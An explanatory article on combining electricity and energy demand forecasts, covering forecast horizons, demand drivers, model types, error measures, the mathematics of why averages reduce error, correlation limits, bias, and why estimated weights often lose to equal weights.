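# Combining forecasts of energy demand: when averages and hybrid models beat the best single model

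## What is forecast, and what it means to combine models

Load forecasting means estimating how much electricity customers will use later. Load is electricity demand at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A small industrial site draws between a few kilowatts and about a megawatt, and a large country draws tens of gigawatts. Load forecasting is as old as the electricity industry, and for most of that time forecasters gave a single figure for each hour with no range around it, as Hong and Fan observe in *Probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016). Many forecasters now combine models by averaging their results, weighting each model by its past performance, or building one model into another. This often lowers the error, but how often depends on which models are combined and what the result is compared with.

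Forecasters also predict demand for other forms of energy. District heating operators, for example, forecast a city's heat demand to schedule their boilers and heat stores. OpenSTEF's *Intro to Energy Forecasting* lists this use alongside several for electricity grids. Most research on combining forecasts, though, concerns electricity.

### Who needs forecasts, and how far ahead

Supply has to match load at every moment, so the operator of a transmission grid needs forecasts from a few minutes to a few hours ahead. Electricity retailers care more about the next day's load, because they buy much of their power on a market that closes the day before. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) describes this division for France. Forecasts up to a week ahead also guide unit commitment, the decision about which power stations to start and keep running. Forecasts weeks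 to months ahead are used to plan maintenance and fuel stocks, and those from one year to several decades ahead guide investment in new plant, according to IEEE's *Load forecasting*. Regulators, large industrial customers, banks, trading firms and insurers use load forecasts too, as the forecasting researcher Tao Hong noted in the abstract of a talk at Tsinghua University.

The labels "short-term" and "long-term" don't reliably indicate a forecast's horizon. Hong (2014), in *very short short medium long term load forecasting*, gives the example of a distribution company that calls one to five years "short term" and a grid operator that calls two weeks "long term". Stating the horizon in hours or years is safer.

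The task does, however, change as the horizon grows, for physical and economic reasons. Dumas and Cornélusse (2019), in *Classification of load forecasting studies by forecasting problem*, describe a scheme from earlier work that divides horizons at one day, two weeks and three years. Within a day, temperature changes little enough that past load alone may suffice. From one day to two weeks ahead, the forecaster needs temperature and can get usable forecasts of it. Beyond two weeks, weather forecasts lose their value and the forecaster has to simulate temperature instead. Beyond about three years, economic growth has to be simulated too. The forecasts that the Austrian grid operator APG publishes fit this pattern. Its day-, week-, month- and year-ahead forecasts all use past load and the type of day, but only the day-ahead forecast also uses a temperature forecast.

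### What moves demand

*Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) splits load at time $t$ into five parts, and the split is a convenient map of the subject:

$$y_t = \text{trend}_t + \text{calendar}_t + \text{recent load}_t + \text{weather}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is whatever the other four leave unexplained.

The calendar term covers people's routines. Load falls at night and rises in the morning, weekdays differ from weekends, and a public holiday on a Wednesday differs from an ordinary Wednesday. In France, consumption is higher in winter than in summer and drops noticeably in August.

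*Model selection confidence sets for time series models* (2026), a study of hourly load in Italy, describes temperature and the calendar as the most widely acknowledged drivers of demand. Demand rises in cold weather because of electric heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning, but small temperature changes on mild days have little effect. The study therefore includes the square of temperature as well as temperature itself. It also includes a marker for the first COVID-19 lockdown and the load one, two and three hours earlier, because demand that is unusually high now will probably still be high in an hour.

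A forecaster has to rely on a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, and weather models disagree. In the French study, the difference between the temperature forecasts of two weather models, Arpege and HRES, had a standard deviation of 0.57°C. Two copies of the same load model will therefore give different load forecasts if each uses a different weather model. This is one of the easiest ways to produce multiple forecasts to combine.

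In forecasts years ahead, the trend term and the economic activity behind it matter most. *A Stability-Driven Framework for Long-Term Hourly Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2025) forecasts Singapore's demand using only past hourly load and gross domestic product (GDP). It warns that the link between GDP and demand may weaken where efficiency policies hold demand down or electrification raises it independently of economic growth. *Advancing Long-Term Forecasting for Tomorrow’s Grid* (2025), in the trade magazine T&D World, reports that electric vehicles and large new customers create similar difficulties for planners.

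### The kinds of model

Six families of model supply nearly all the forecasts that go into combinations.

- Autoregression forecasts load as a weighted sum of its own earlier values, such as the last few hours and the same hour a week ago. ARIMA, the best-known extension, also uses past forecast errors and can work with changes in load instead of its level.
- Exponential smoothing keeps running estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern and nudges them towards each new observation, so that old data gradually lose influence.
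- Regression ties load to outside variables such as temperature and type of day through fixed coefficients. Additive models replace the straight lines with smooth curves, one for each variable or small group of variables, and add them up.
- Tree ensembles consist of many regression trees. A tree sorts past hours into groups by yes-or-no questions (is it a weekday? is it below 5°C?) and forecasts the mean load of the group into which the new hour falls.
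- Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of simple functions with many adjustable weights, and can pick up curved relationships and interactions that nobody specified beforehand.
- Pretrained models, also called time-series foundation models, are large networks that their developers have trained on many series from many fields. They can forecast a new series without further training, which Manning's *Understanding foundation models* calls working "zero-shot".

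The newest of these, pretrained models, already have a chapter in the Python edition of a standard textbook, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Forecasting principles and practice the pythonic way* (2025).

### Measuring the error

Three measures recur in the literature. If $y_t$ is the actual load and $f_t$ the forecast for each of $n$ hours, the mean absolute error, root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error are

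$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum|y_t-f_t|,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum(y_t-f_t)^2},\qquad \text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\sum\frac{|y_t-f_t|}{y_t}.$$

Lower is better for all three. Take four hours on a small regional grid:

| Hour | Actual load (MW) | Forecast (MW) | Absolute error (MW) | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00 | 800 | 840 | 40 | 5% |
| 10:00 | 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 2% |
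| 18:00 | 1,250 | 1,150 | 100 | 8% |
| 22:00 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 20 | 2% |

The MAE is 180/4 = 45 MW and the MAPE is 17/4 = 4.25%. The squared errors add up to 12,400, so their mean is 3,100 and the RMSE is about 55.7 MW. The evening peak contributes 10,000 of the 12,400, which is why people concerned about rare large misses tend to prefer RMSE. MAPE allows comparison between a town and a country, but it also gives the same miss a higher percentage when load is low. An error of 100 MW at 04:00 would have counted as 12.5%.

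The choice of error measure can change which model ranks best. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) point out in *Forecasting*, a review by dozens of specialists, that the median of the possible outcomes minimises expected absolute error, while the mean minimises expected squared error. The median and mean differ when large surprises are more likely in one direction than the other, so a model tuned for MAE can do worse than another on RMSE.

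These measures are of little use on data used to fit the model, because a flexible model can fit last year's load almost perfectly and still forecast badly. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* emphasizes performance on "new data that were not used when fitting the model". Researchers therefore divide the record by date into training, validation and test periods, in that order. They fit the model on the training period, then use the validation period to compare versions, choose settings and, when combining models, choose the weights. They should use the test period only to measure the error.

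Most of the evidence on load comes from back-tests, which replay past data as if the forecasts had been made at the time. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) reports a typical large one. Each midnight from March 2024 to the end of February 2025, every model forecast the next 48 half-hours from the history up to that point. This produced about 177,000 daily forecasts for low-voltage feeders, the local lines that supply homes and small businesses. A back-test understates the error if it uses information that nobody had when the forecast was due, a problem called leakage. This happens, for example, when a model receives the temperature recorded later instead of the temperature forecast available at midnight.

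### Combinations and hybrids

Suppose a regression forecasts 1,200 MW for six o'clock tomorrow evening and a neural network, working independently, forecasts 1,240 MW. Their simple mean, 1,220 MW, is a combination, which is a forecast computed from the finished forecasts of several models. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) require these models to be "separate" and "non-interfering".

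Suppose instead that the neural network predicts the regression's errors. The regression again forecasts 1,200 MW, the network predicts that this is 30 MW too low, and the system as a whole forecasts 1,230 MW. The network's output is a correction to the regression's forecast, so it can't be used without the regression. A single forecasting system like this, in which models of different kinds depend on one another, is called a hybrid.

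*Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts* (2018) reports that Nowotarski and colleagues combined eight "sister" load forecasts, which came from closely related models, and that the result beat the best individual forecast. Petropoulos and his co-authors describe a hybrid built by Sideratos and colleagues, in which one type of neural network makes a first forecast and a second type uses that forecast as an input to produce the final one.

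A combination keeps each model's separate forecast, so anyone can work out how much combining them improved accuracy. To learn how much a hybrid gains from joining its parts, a researcher has to rebuild it without one of them and run it again.

Authors use the words "hybrid" and "single" inconsistently. *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression* (2016), an entry to a forecasting competition, calls its forecast a "hybrid", but for most of the month that forecast is a weighted average of two finished forecasts, which makes it a combination. A random forest, one of the tree ensembles described above, averages the forecasts of hundreds of trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Petropoulos and colleagues explain its success by the same mechanism that makes an average of human experts work. A study reporting that an average of five models failed to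 beat a "single" random forest has therefore compared an average of five forecasts with an average of hundreds.

### Three benchmarks

The claim that a combination "beats the individual models" can mean at least three things. The combination may have a lower error than the mean of its members' errors, which is the error to expect from picking a member at random. It may have a lower error than the best member in hindsight, the one most accurate over the test period. Or it may have a lower error than the member a forecaster would have chosen in advance as the best, using earlier data.

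A two-hour test can show how the three differ, but it is far too short to prove anything. The errors below are forecast minus actual load, in MW.

| | MAE in validation period | Error, test hour 1 | Error, test hour 2 | MAE in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 25 | +80 | −70 | 75 |
| Member B | 30 | +10 | −20 | 15 |
| Member C | 35 | −30 | +30 | 30 |
| Equal-weight average | – | +20 | −20 | 20 |

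The members' MAEs have a mean of (75 + 15 + 30)/3 = 40 MW, and the equal-weight average of their forecasts has half that, 20 MW. A forecaster choosing a member by its validation-period results would have picked A, with an MAE of 75 MW, so the average beats that choice too. It loses to B, which has an MAE of 15 MW. If B had also led in the validation period, the forecaster would have picked B, and the average would have lost to the member chosen in advance.

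The average member is the weakest of these benchmarks, because the MAE of an equal-weight average can never exceed the mean MAE of its members. The best member in hindsight is the hardest to beat, but nobody can know which it is when making the forecast. A utility has to decide beforehand whether to combine models or rely on one, so the comparison that matters in practice is with the member chosen in advance.

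*To combine or not to combine* (Hibon and Evgeniou, 2005) shows that the benefit of combining can depend on whether forecasts are selected with knowledge of the outcome. On the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition, the best individual forecasts in hindsight were on average as accurate as the best combinations. When the researchers instead used a selection rule that needed no knowledge of the outcome, the combinations it picked were significantly more accurate than the individual forecasts it picked, and their accuracy varied less. They concluded that combining reduces risk but does not improve the best case.

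*Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* (2026) found something similar for power quality measurements, which are grid data but not demand. The best combination beat the best individual model in 62% of comparisons, with a median gain of about 4% in those cases. The main benefit of combining was avoiding the extreme failures that come from picking a poor model.

### Where the idea came from

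Averaging estimates is much older than load forecasting by computer. Laplace considered how to combine two statistical estimates in 1818, and in 1906 Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to its actual weight. Researchers usually date the modern literature from Bates and Granger's 1969 paper, *The Combination of Forecasts*. They took two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighted each by its past errors, and showed that the combined forecast could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

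Many statisticians disliked combining forecasts. They had been trained to identify the process behind the data and model it correctly, and in a published 1974 discussion several remarked that if a second forecast improved on an ARIMA model, the ARIMA model must have been wrong. That is true, but it helps only a forecaster who can find the right model. The case for combining assumes that nobody can, and that different models capture different parts of the available information.

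Tests on large collections of data did more than argument to settle the matter. In the first of the M-competitions, run by Spyros Makridakis on 1,001 series and reported in 1982, the simple average outperformed both the individual methods and a more elaborate combination. In *Averages of Forecasts*, Makridakis and Winkler then found that as they added methods to the average, accuracy improved and depended less on which methods they chose.

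Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 publications from forecasting, psychology, statistics and management science. The results were "virtually unanimous" that combining forecasts improves accuracy, and simple methods often worked reasonably well compared with complex ones. Clemen had no settled explanation for why the simple methods worked, and put finding one first on a list of directions for future research.

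## Why an average can have a smaller error than its members

Averaging lowers squared error partly for a purely arithmetic reason, which applies to any set of forecasts, good or bad, whether they cover a single hour or a year.

### The spread identity

Let $y$ be the actual load, $f_1,\dots,f_M$ the forecasts of $M$ members and $\bar f$ their equal-weight average. Each member's error is the error of the average plus that member's own distance from the average:

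$$f_i-y=(\bar f-y)+(f_i-\bar f).$$

Now square both sides and take the mean over the members. The cross term drops out, because the distances above and below the average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2 .$$

The squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the members minus their spread, which is their mean squared distance from the average. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called this spread "ambiguity" and used the identity to build a method for training groups of networks. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) sets out the algebra for unequal weights too. The identity still holds as long as the weights sum to one and both means use them.

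Suppose demand is 50,000 MW and three models forecast 49,000, 50,600 and 51,200 MW. Their errors are −1,000, +600 and +1,200 MW, so their mean squared error is 933,333. The forecasts average 50,267 MW, and their mean squared distance from that average is 862,222. Subtracting this from the mean squared error leaves 71,111, which is the square of the average's 267 MW error. The first row of this table shows that case, and the other two rows keep the same forecasts but change the actual demand.

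| Actual load (MW) | Members' errors (MW) | Members' mean squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average | Error of the average (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | −1,000, +600, +1,200 | 933,333 | 862,222 | 71,111 | +267 |
| 50,600 | −1,600, 0, +600 | 973,333 | 862,222 | 111,111 | −333 |
| 52,000 | −3,000, −1,400, −800 | 3,866,667 | 862,222 | 3,004,444 | −1,733 |

Because the spread can't be negative, the identity guarantees that the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the mean of its members' squared errors, but not that the average beats the best member. In the first row the average beats every member. In the second it loses to a member that is exactly right, and in the third it misses by more than twice as much as the best member.

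The third row also shows a difference between error measures. All three members are too low, so the average's absolute error of 1,733 MW is exactly the mean of theirs. Averaging lowers absolute error only in hours when the members fall on both sides of the actual load.

A forecaster can compute the spread before the outcome is known. Krogh and Vedelsby note that the spread sets a minimum for the members' mean squared error. With these three forecasts, the members' RMSE for the hour must be at least 929 MW, whatever demand turns out to be. A small spread does not guarantee a small error. Three models that all forecast 50,000 MW have no spread, but all three may be wrong by 3,000 MW.

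Making the members of an average disagree more usually makes each of them less accurate, so it reduces the combined error only if the extra spread outweighs those individual losses. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to reproduce a simple square wave from 200 examples, and held back a different 40 examples from each so that the networks would differ more. Averaged over 12 runs, the combined error was the same as when every network saw all 200. In other set-ups, the error was sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

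### Two members

Over a whole year, the result depends on how the members' errors move together. Take two unbiased members, meaning that their errors average zero, with error standard deviations $\sigma_1\le\sigma_2$ and error correlation $r$. (For an unbiased forecast the standard deviation of the error is the same thing as the RMSE.) The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is

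$$\sigma^2_{\text{avg}}=\tfrac14\left(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2r\sigma_1\sigma_2\right).$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, the last term vanishes and the average beats the better member whenever $\sigma_2^2<3\sigma_1^2$. A model with almost three times the mean squared error of the better one can still improve it. To allow for correlation, write $k=\sigma_2/\sigma_1$. The average then wins if $k^2+2rk-3<0$, which means

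$$k<-r+\sqrt{r^2+3}.$$

The average of two forecasts beats the better one if the worse one's error standard deviation is less than 1.73 times the better one's when their errors are uncorrelated ($r=0$). The limit falls to 1.30 times at $r=0.5$ and 1.05 times at $r=0.9$. At $r=0.9$, then, averaging in a second model whose standard deviation is 6% larger gives a worse forecast than using the better model alone.

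Incremona and De Nicolao (2021), in *Regularization methods for the short-term forecasting of the Italian electric load*, provide a test on real demand. They averaged the day-ahead forecast of Terna, the Italian grid operator, with regressions of their own that used past load and no weather data. Their best regressions draw on the whole of the previous day's load profile with smoothed weights. The most stripped-down version uses only the same quarter-hour of the day before, after subtracting the load a week earlier. These are some of their results for 2017, with RMSE in GW:

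| Regression averaged with Terna | Load forecast | Terna | Regression | Ratio | Average | Average against Terna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed | Each quarter-hour | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.85 | −20% |
| Stripped-down | Each quarter-hour | 1.06 | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.03 | −3% |
| Smoothed | Daily mean | 0.62 | 0.73 | 1.18 | 0.52 | −16% |
| Stripped-down | Daily mean | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.76 | +23% |

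The gain shrinks as the ratio grows, and in the last row averaging made the forecast worse. The ratio there, 1.81, is above the limit even for uncorrelated errors. In 2018 and 2019 the simplified regression was closer in accuracy to Terna's forecast, and averaging the two lowered the daily error by 12–13%.

For the smoothed regression in 2017, the two-member formula gives a mean squared error of 0.72 GW², and the measured value was 0.71. This close match is weak evidence for the formula, because Incremona and De Nicolao took the variances and covariance from the same test year. The correlation between the two forecasts' errors is more informative. It was only 0.26 to 0.31 over the three years, probably in large part because Terna used temperature and the regression didn't. The test also left out holidays and most of August, when both forecasts might well have erred in the same direction.

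The headline improvement of around 30% is relative to Terna's forecast. In 2019, the RMSE was 1.20 GW for Terna, 0.99 GW for the smoothed regression, and 0.88 GW for the average. The average's error was therefore 27% below Terna's but only 11% below that of the smoothed regression, its better member.

### Many members and the correlation limit

For $M$ unbiased members, Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, reduces the error variance of the average to two quantities, the mean variance of the members' errors $\bar V$ and the mean covariance between pairs of them $\bar C$:

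$$\sigma^2_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{M}\bar V+\frac{M-1}{M}\bar C .$$

With ten members, the variances count for a tenth of the result and the covariances for nine tenths. If all members are equally good, with variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $r$ between every pair, the formula becomes

$$\sigma^2_{\text{avg}}=\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

Adding members shrinks the second term but does not change the first. The RMSE of the average can therefore never fall below $\sqrt r$ times that of one member. The table gives the percentage by which averaging lowers the RMSE.

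| Error correlation | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 55% | 68% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 34% | 39% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 26% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 5.1% |

When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten members lowers the RMSE by 4.6%, and averaging a thousand lowers it by only another half a percentage point. Averaging two members whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 lowers the RMSE more than averaging any number with a correlation of 0.7.

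Forecasts of the same quantity rarely have weakly correlated errors. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) compares 1,229 pairs of professional forecasters of US economic output. Only one pair had negatively correlated errors, few had correlations below 0.4, and the most common value was close to 1. For solar output, *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.71 to 0.74 between a neural network's errors and those of four other models when the test days were scattered at random through the record. When the models had to forecast days later than any in their training data, as in real use, the correlations rose to between 0.81 and 0.88. With a correlation of 0.85, averaging ten equally good members would give an RMSE about 7% lower than that of a single member.

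In practice members also differ in accuracy, which makes it harder for the average to beat the best one. Käso derives two thresholds for the mean correlation that depend only on the number of members and the ratio between the smallest and largest error variance. If there are ten members and the worst has twice the error variance of the best, the average should beat the best member in practically every case when the mean correlation is at most 0.44, and it usually will up to about 0.63.

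Käso checked this on the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, averaging the five, ten or fifteen most accurate of 25 forecasts for each series. Below the stricter threshold, the average nearly always beat the member that turned out to be best. It did so in 71.5% of cases between the two thresholds, and in only a few percent of cases above the looser one for most kinds of series. The thresholds depend on errors that are known only afterwards, so they explain when averages win but can't be used to predict it. They still suggest looking for members of similar accuracy before adding more, since the number of members hardly matters beyond about ten.

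### What makes demand models err together

Part of every forecast error comes from events nobody could have foreseen, such as a steelworks shutting down without notice. Elliott models each forecaster's error as a component common to everyone plus a component of the forecaster's own. Averaging enough forecasts cancels the individual components but leaves the common one, which is another way to derive the floor in the table. A high correlation between errors isn't always a defect, because errors also become more alike as models improve. The individual components shrink, and the unforeseeable part makes up more of what is left.

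Other shared errors, most obviously those from the weather forecast, are avoidable. *Cointegration of the Daily Electric Power System Load and the Weather* (2007), a study of Bulgarian load, assumes, based on earlier work, that a 2°C rise in the day's average temperature changes demand by 4.6%. If that held on a 50,000 MW system, a 1°C error in the temperature forecast would shift the forecast of every load model that used it by about 1,150 MW in the same direction, and averaging those models would remove almost none of the error. Giving the models different weather forecasts would remove some of it.

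Models also share errors on holidays and other unusual days. *Multivariate Ensemble Forecast Framework for Demand Prediction of Anomalous Days* (2018) attributes the difficulty of forecasting these days to the training data, which contain many ordinary days but few that resemble the unusual one. That shortage affects both regressions and neural networks. If both treat a public holiday as an ordinary Monday, both will forecast too much demand.

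The same goes for the years on which the members were trained. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, trained seven models of French load on data from 2012–2018 and tested them on the first COVID-19 lockdown. The models had quite different designs, but all had been fitted to pre-pandemic routines, and their errors suddenly became large. Bad weather forecasts can't have been the cause, because every model used recorded temperatures.

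Averaging many models may reduce error only slightly if their errors are correlated, as they are in disease forecasting. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured a mean error correlation of about 0.60 among models that forecast US COVID-19 cases. By the formula above, averaging ten equally good models with that correlation lowers the error variance only as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones would. When the models were sorted into three groups, the mean correlation within groups was 0.82. Dudley and Eisenberg suspect that the correlation arises partly because modelers tune for individual accuracy, often on the same data, and aren't rewarded for building models that differ in useful ways. The correlations are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it.

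In a 1969 paper, reprinted in Granger's *Essays in Econometrics* (2001), Bates and Granger described two ways that forecasts can add independent information to each other. One forecast may use variables that the other ignores, or it may assume a different relationship between the same variables. They warned that the second kind of difference in particular does not necessarily make the average better than the better forecast. The Italian result fits the first kind, since only one of the two forecasts used temperature.

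Averaging tends to reduce error less when the members share a design. *Ensemble Forecasting of Monthly Electricity Demand using Pattern Similarity-based Methods* (2020) combined models that all forecast by finding similar patterns in past demand, and found no "spectacular" improvement over the members. Of the five ways it tried to make the members differ, training them on different subsets of the data and giving them different subsets of the input variables worked best.

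Members can also differ in how fast they adapt. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues give this as one reason combinations do well when the process behind the data changes abruptly. A slow model is steadier in normal times, but a fast one recovers sooner after a break, and a forecaster rarely knows in advance whether a break is coming.

### Bias

The formulas for two and for many members assume unbiased forecasts, but real forecasts often run too high or too low for months. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023) found a seasonal bias of this kind in a grid operator's day-ahead load forecasts from 2016 to 2019.

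Mean squared error is the variance of the error plus the square of the bias, and the bias of an average is the average of the members' biases. If one member runs 300 MW too high and another 300 MW too low, their average has no bias. If both run 300 MW too high, so does the average, and adding ten more members like them changes nothing. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), which concerns groups of forecasting agents, writes the spread identity for members with a common bias as

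$$\text{MSE}_{\text{avg}}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}-\text{spread}.$$

Here the variance is the mean variance of the members. Spread reduces it and leaves the squared bias in place.

When only one of two members is biased, averaging them halves the bias and so divides its square by four. Terna's forecasts for 2019 were on average 0.65 GW too high, which accounts for about 30% of their mean squared error. The smoothed regression had almost no bias, and averaging the two reduced the bias to about 0.36 GW. This helps explain why the average beat Terna by so much that year, but subtracting Terna's recent mean error might have given some of the same improvement without a second model.

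A bias common to all members needs a correction of that sort, because averaging can't remove it. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, a combination always lies between its lowest and highest member. If a lockdown cuts demand to 48 GW while every member forecasts between 55 and 58 GW, the combination can't go below 55 GW. Wang, Goude and Yao therefore added corrected forecasts to the original ones, so that the combination could fall outside the original members' range.

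### Insurance against picking the wrong model

Averaging can help even when the members' errors never cancel. Suppose two models always forecast too much, one by 500 MW and the other by 1,500 MW, and the forecaster does not know which is which. Picking one at random gives an expected absolute error of 1,000 MW and an RMSE of 1,118 MW. The average of the two forecasts is always 1,000 MW too high, so its absolute error and RMSE are both 1,000 MW. Averaging avoids the 1,500 MW error, so it does better on any measure that, like RMSE, penalises large errors more than proportionally.

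The benefit of averaging depends on how well the forecaster can identify the better model. If the chance of picking it is $p$, the expected squared error of picking is $250{,}000\,p+2{,}250{,}000\,(1-p)$, against 1,000,000 for the average. Picking therefore has the lower expected squared error when $p$ exceeds 62.5%. For absolute error, the threshold is 50%. Using one model alone makes more sense when it has led clearly and consistently over a long record, while averaging is preferable when the record is short, the models perform similarly or conditions are changing. Weights based on past errors are also hard to choose because the forecaster has to estimate them from the same limited record.

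The US forecasts of COVID-19 deaths illustrate the difference between the best member in hindsight and a typical one. Dudley and Eisenberg report results for 28 models from April 2020 to November 2021, with each model's MAE divided by that of a naive forecast that repeated the latest figure. The combination scored 0.66, about 1% lower than the best model's 0.67 and 24% lower than the median model's 0.87. Cancellation of errors and insurance against choosing a poor model both contribute to the 24%, but we can't tell from these scores how much each contributes. In influenza forecasting, the corresponding combination ranked second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022, well above the worst models both times.

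In *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters*, a plain mean or median was enough to provide this protection. But when one member is predictably much worse than the others, an equal-weight average still gives its errors the same weight as the others' in every hour.

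## Why estimated weights often lose to equal weights

Forecasters can give less weight to a member that is usually worse than another, but they have to estimate the weights from past errors, and the resulting combination is often less accurate than the plain mean. The right weights can't give a larger expected squared error than equal weights, because equal weights are one of the options.

### The best weights for two members

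Take two unbiased members again, with error standard deviations $\sigma_1\le\sigma_2$ and error correlation $r$. If the better member gets weight $w$ and the other gets $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)r\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

Plotted against $w$, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight at the lowest point, which Bates and Granger derived in 1969:

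$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

If the two members are equally accurate, each gets a weight of one half, whatever their correlation. If the correlation equals $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, the worse member gets zero weight, and at higher correlations its weight is negative.

A negative weight can make sense. Suppose the worse member's error is always one and a half times the better member's, in the same direction. If the worse member forecasts 300 MW more than the better one, the better one must be 600 MW too high. Weights of 3 on the better member and −2 on the worse one then give exactly the right forecast. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later*, discusses a related case from Granger, in which forecasters share some public information and each also has some private information. A plain average gives too much weight to the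 public information. The best combination adds up all $N$ forecasts and subtracts $N-1$ times the forecast based on the public information alone.

These weights are sensitive to the correlation. Let the standard deviations be 1,000 and 1,050 MW:

| Error correlation | Best weight on the worse member |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 45% |
| 0.80 | 38% |
| 0.90 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 2% |
| 0.97 | −28% |

If the true correlation is 0.90, a forecaster with 30 days of errors could easily estimate it as 0.95 and give almost no weight to a member that should get a quarter. When errors in the estimated standard deviations are included as well, a weight estimated from 30 independent days has a standard deviation of about 39 percentage points.

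### Ways of estimating weights

The simplest method makes each member's weight proportional to the inverse of its past mean squared error:

$$w_i=\frac{1/\text{MSE}_i}{\sum_j 1/\text{MSE}_j}.$$

It ignores correlations, so the weights always lie between zero and one. They also stay close to equal unless the members differ a lot. In the example they would be 52% and 48%.

Least-squares regression uses the correlations as well. The forecaster regresses past load on the members' past forecasts and uses the coefficients as weights. Wang and colleagues describe three versions that Granger and Ramanathan proposed in 1984. The first has no constant and forces the weights to sum to one, which reproduces Bates and Granger's estimated optimal weights. The second drops the restriction on the sum. The third also adds a constant, which can remove a bias that all members share. Granger and Ramanathan preferred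 the third, but each version has one more parameter to estimate than the last, and the coefficients become unstable when members closely resemble one another.

The best weights don't always sum to one. Suppose cold weather will raise load 500 MW above normal tomorrow and darkness will add another 300 MW. One member accounts only for the cold and forecasts +500, while the other accounts only for the darkness and forecasts +300. Their average is +400, but the right answer is +800, which requires a weight of one on each. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) proves that these weights are best when, as here, each member uses one of two independent drivers.

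### Stacking

Stacking generalises the regression approach. A second-level model learns how to turn the members' forecasts into a final one. The second-level model may be a linear regression, as above, or something more flexible, such as a neural network. For load data, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the training record into consecutive blocks, say months.
2. Fit every member on the data before a block and forecast that block. Then move forward a month and repeat.
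3. Collect these forecasts in a table with one column per member, next to the actual load.
4. Fit the second-level model to predict the load from the columns.
5. Refit the members on the whole training record, and pass their new forecasts through the second-level model.
6. Measure the error on a later period that none of these steps used.

The second step keeps models from getting large weights just because they fit their training data well. For example, a regression might err by 1,000 MW on both training and new data, while a tree ensemble errs by 200 MW on its training data but 1,100 MW on new data. Weights inversely proportional to squared error would give the trees 96% of the total if computed on the training data, but about 45% if computed on new data.

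Stacking one series at a time requires a long record. An alternative is to train the second-level model on many series at once, so that it learns which models suit which kinds of series. Wang and colleagues give the example of FFORMA, which uses 42 features of a series to weight nine standard models and came second in the M4 competition.

### The forecast combination puzzle

In 2004 the economists Stock and Watson coined the name "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones in practice. The favourite explanation is estimation error, and for two members the size of its effect is easy to work out. Using any weight $w$ in place of the best one gives an error variance of

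$$V(w)=V(w^*)+(w-w^*)^2D,$$

where $D=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2$ is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights therefore cost $(\tfrac12-w^*)^2D$. Estimated weights cost the average of $(\hat w-w^*)^2D$, where $\hat w$ is the estimate. If the forecaster estimates the weight by least squares from $T$ independent past errors, this average is roughly $V(w^*)/T$.

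Suppose the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations of 1,000 and 1,050 MW and a correlation of 0.90. The best weights would give an RMSE of 993 MW, compared with 999 MW for equal weights and 1,000 MW for the better forecast alone. Weights estimated from 30 days of data give about 1,009 MW, which is worse than equal weights or the better forecast alone. With 365 independent days, the estimated weights give 994 MW, which is better than both.

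In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) use a simulation and a re-examination of one of Stock and Watson's studies to explain why equal weights often beat estimated ones. They attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights, and recommend ignoring correlations between the forecasts' errors when estimating them. By their account, estimation error makes the combined forecast only slightly worse, but the simple average's lead in the studies that gave rise to the puzzle is also small.

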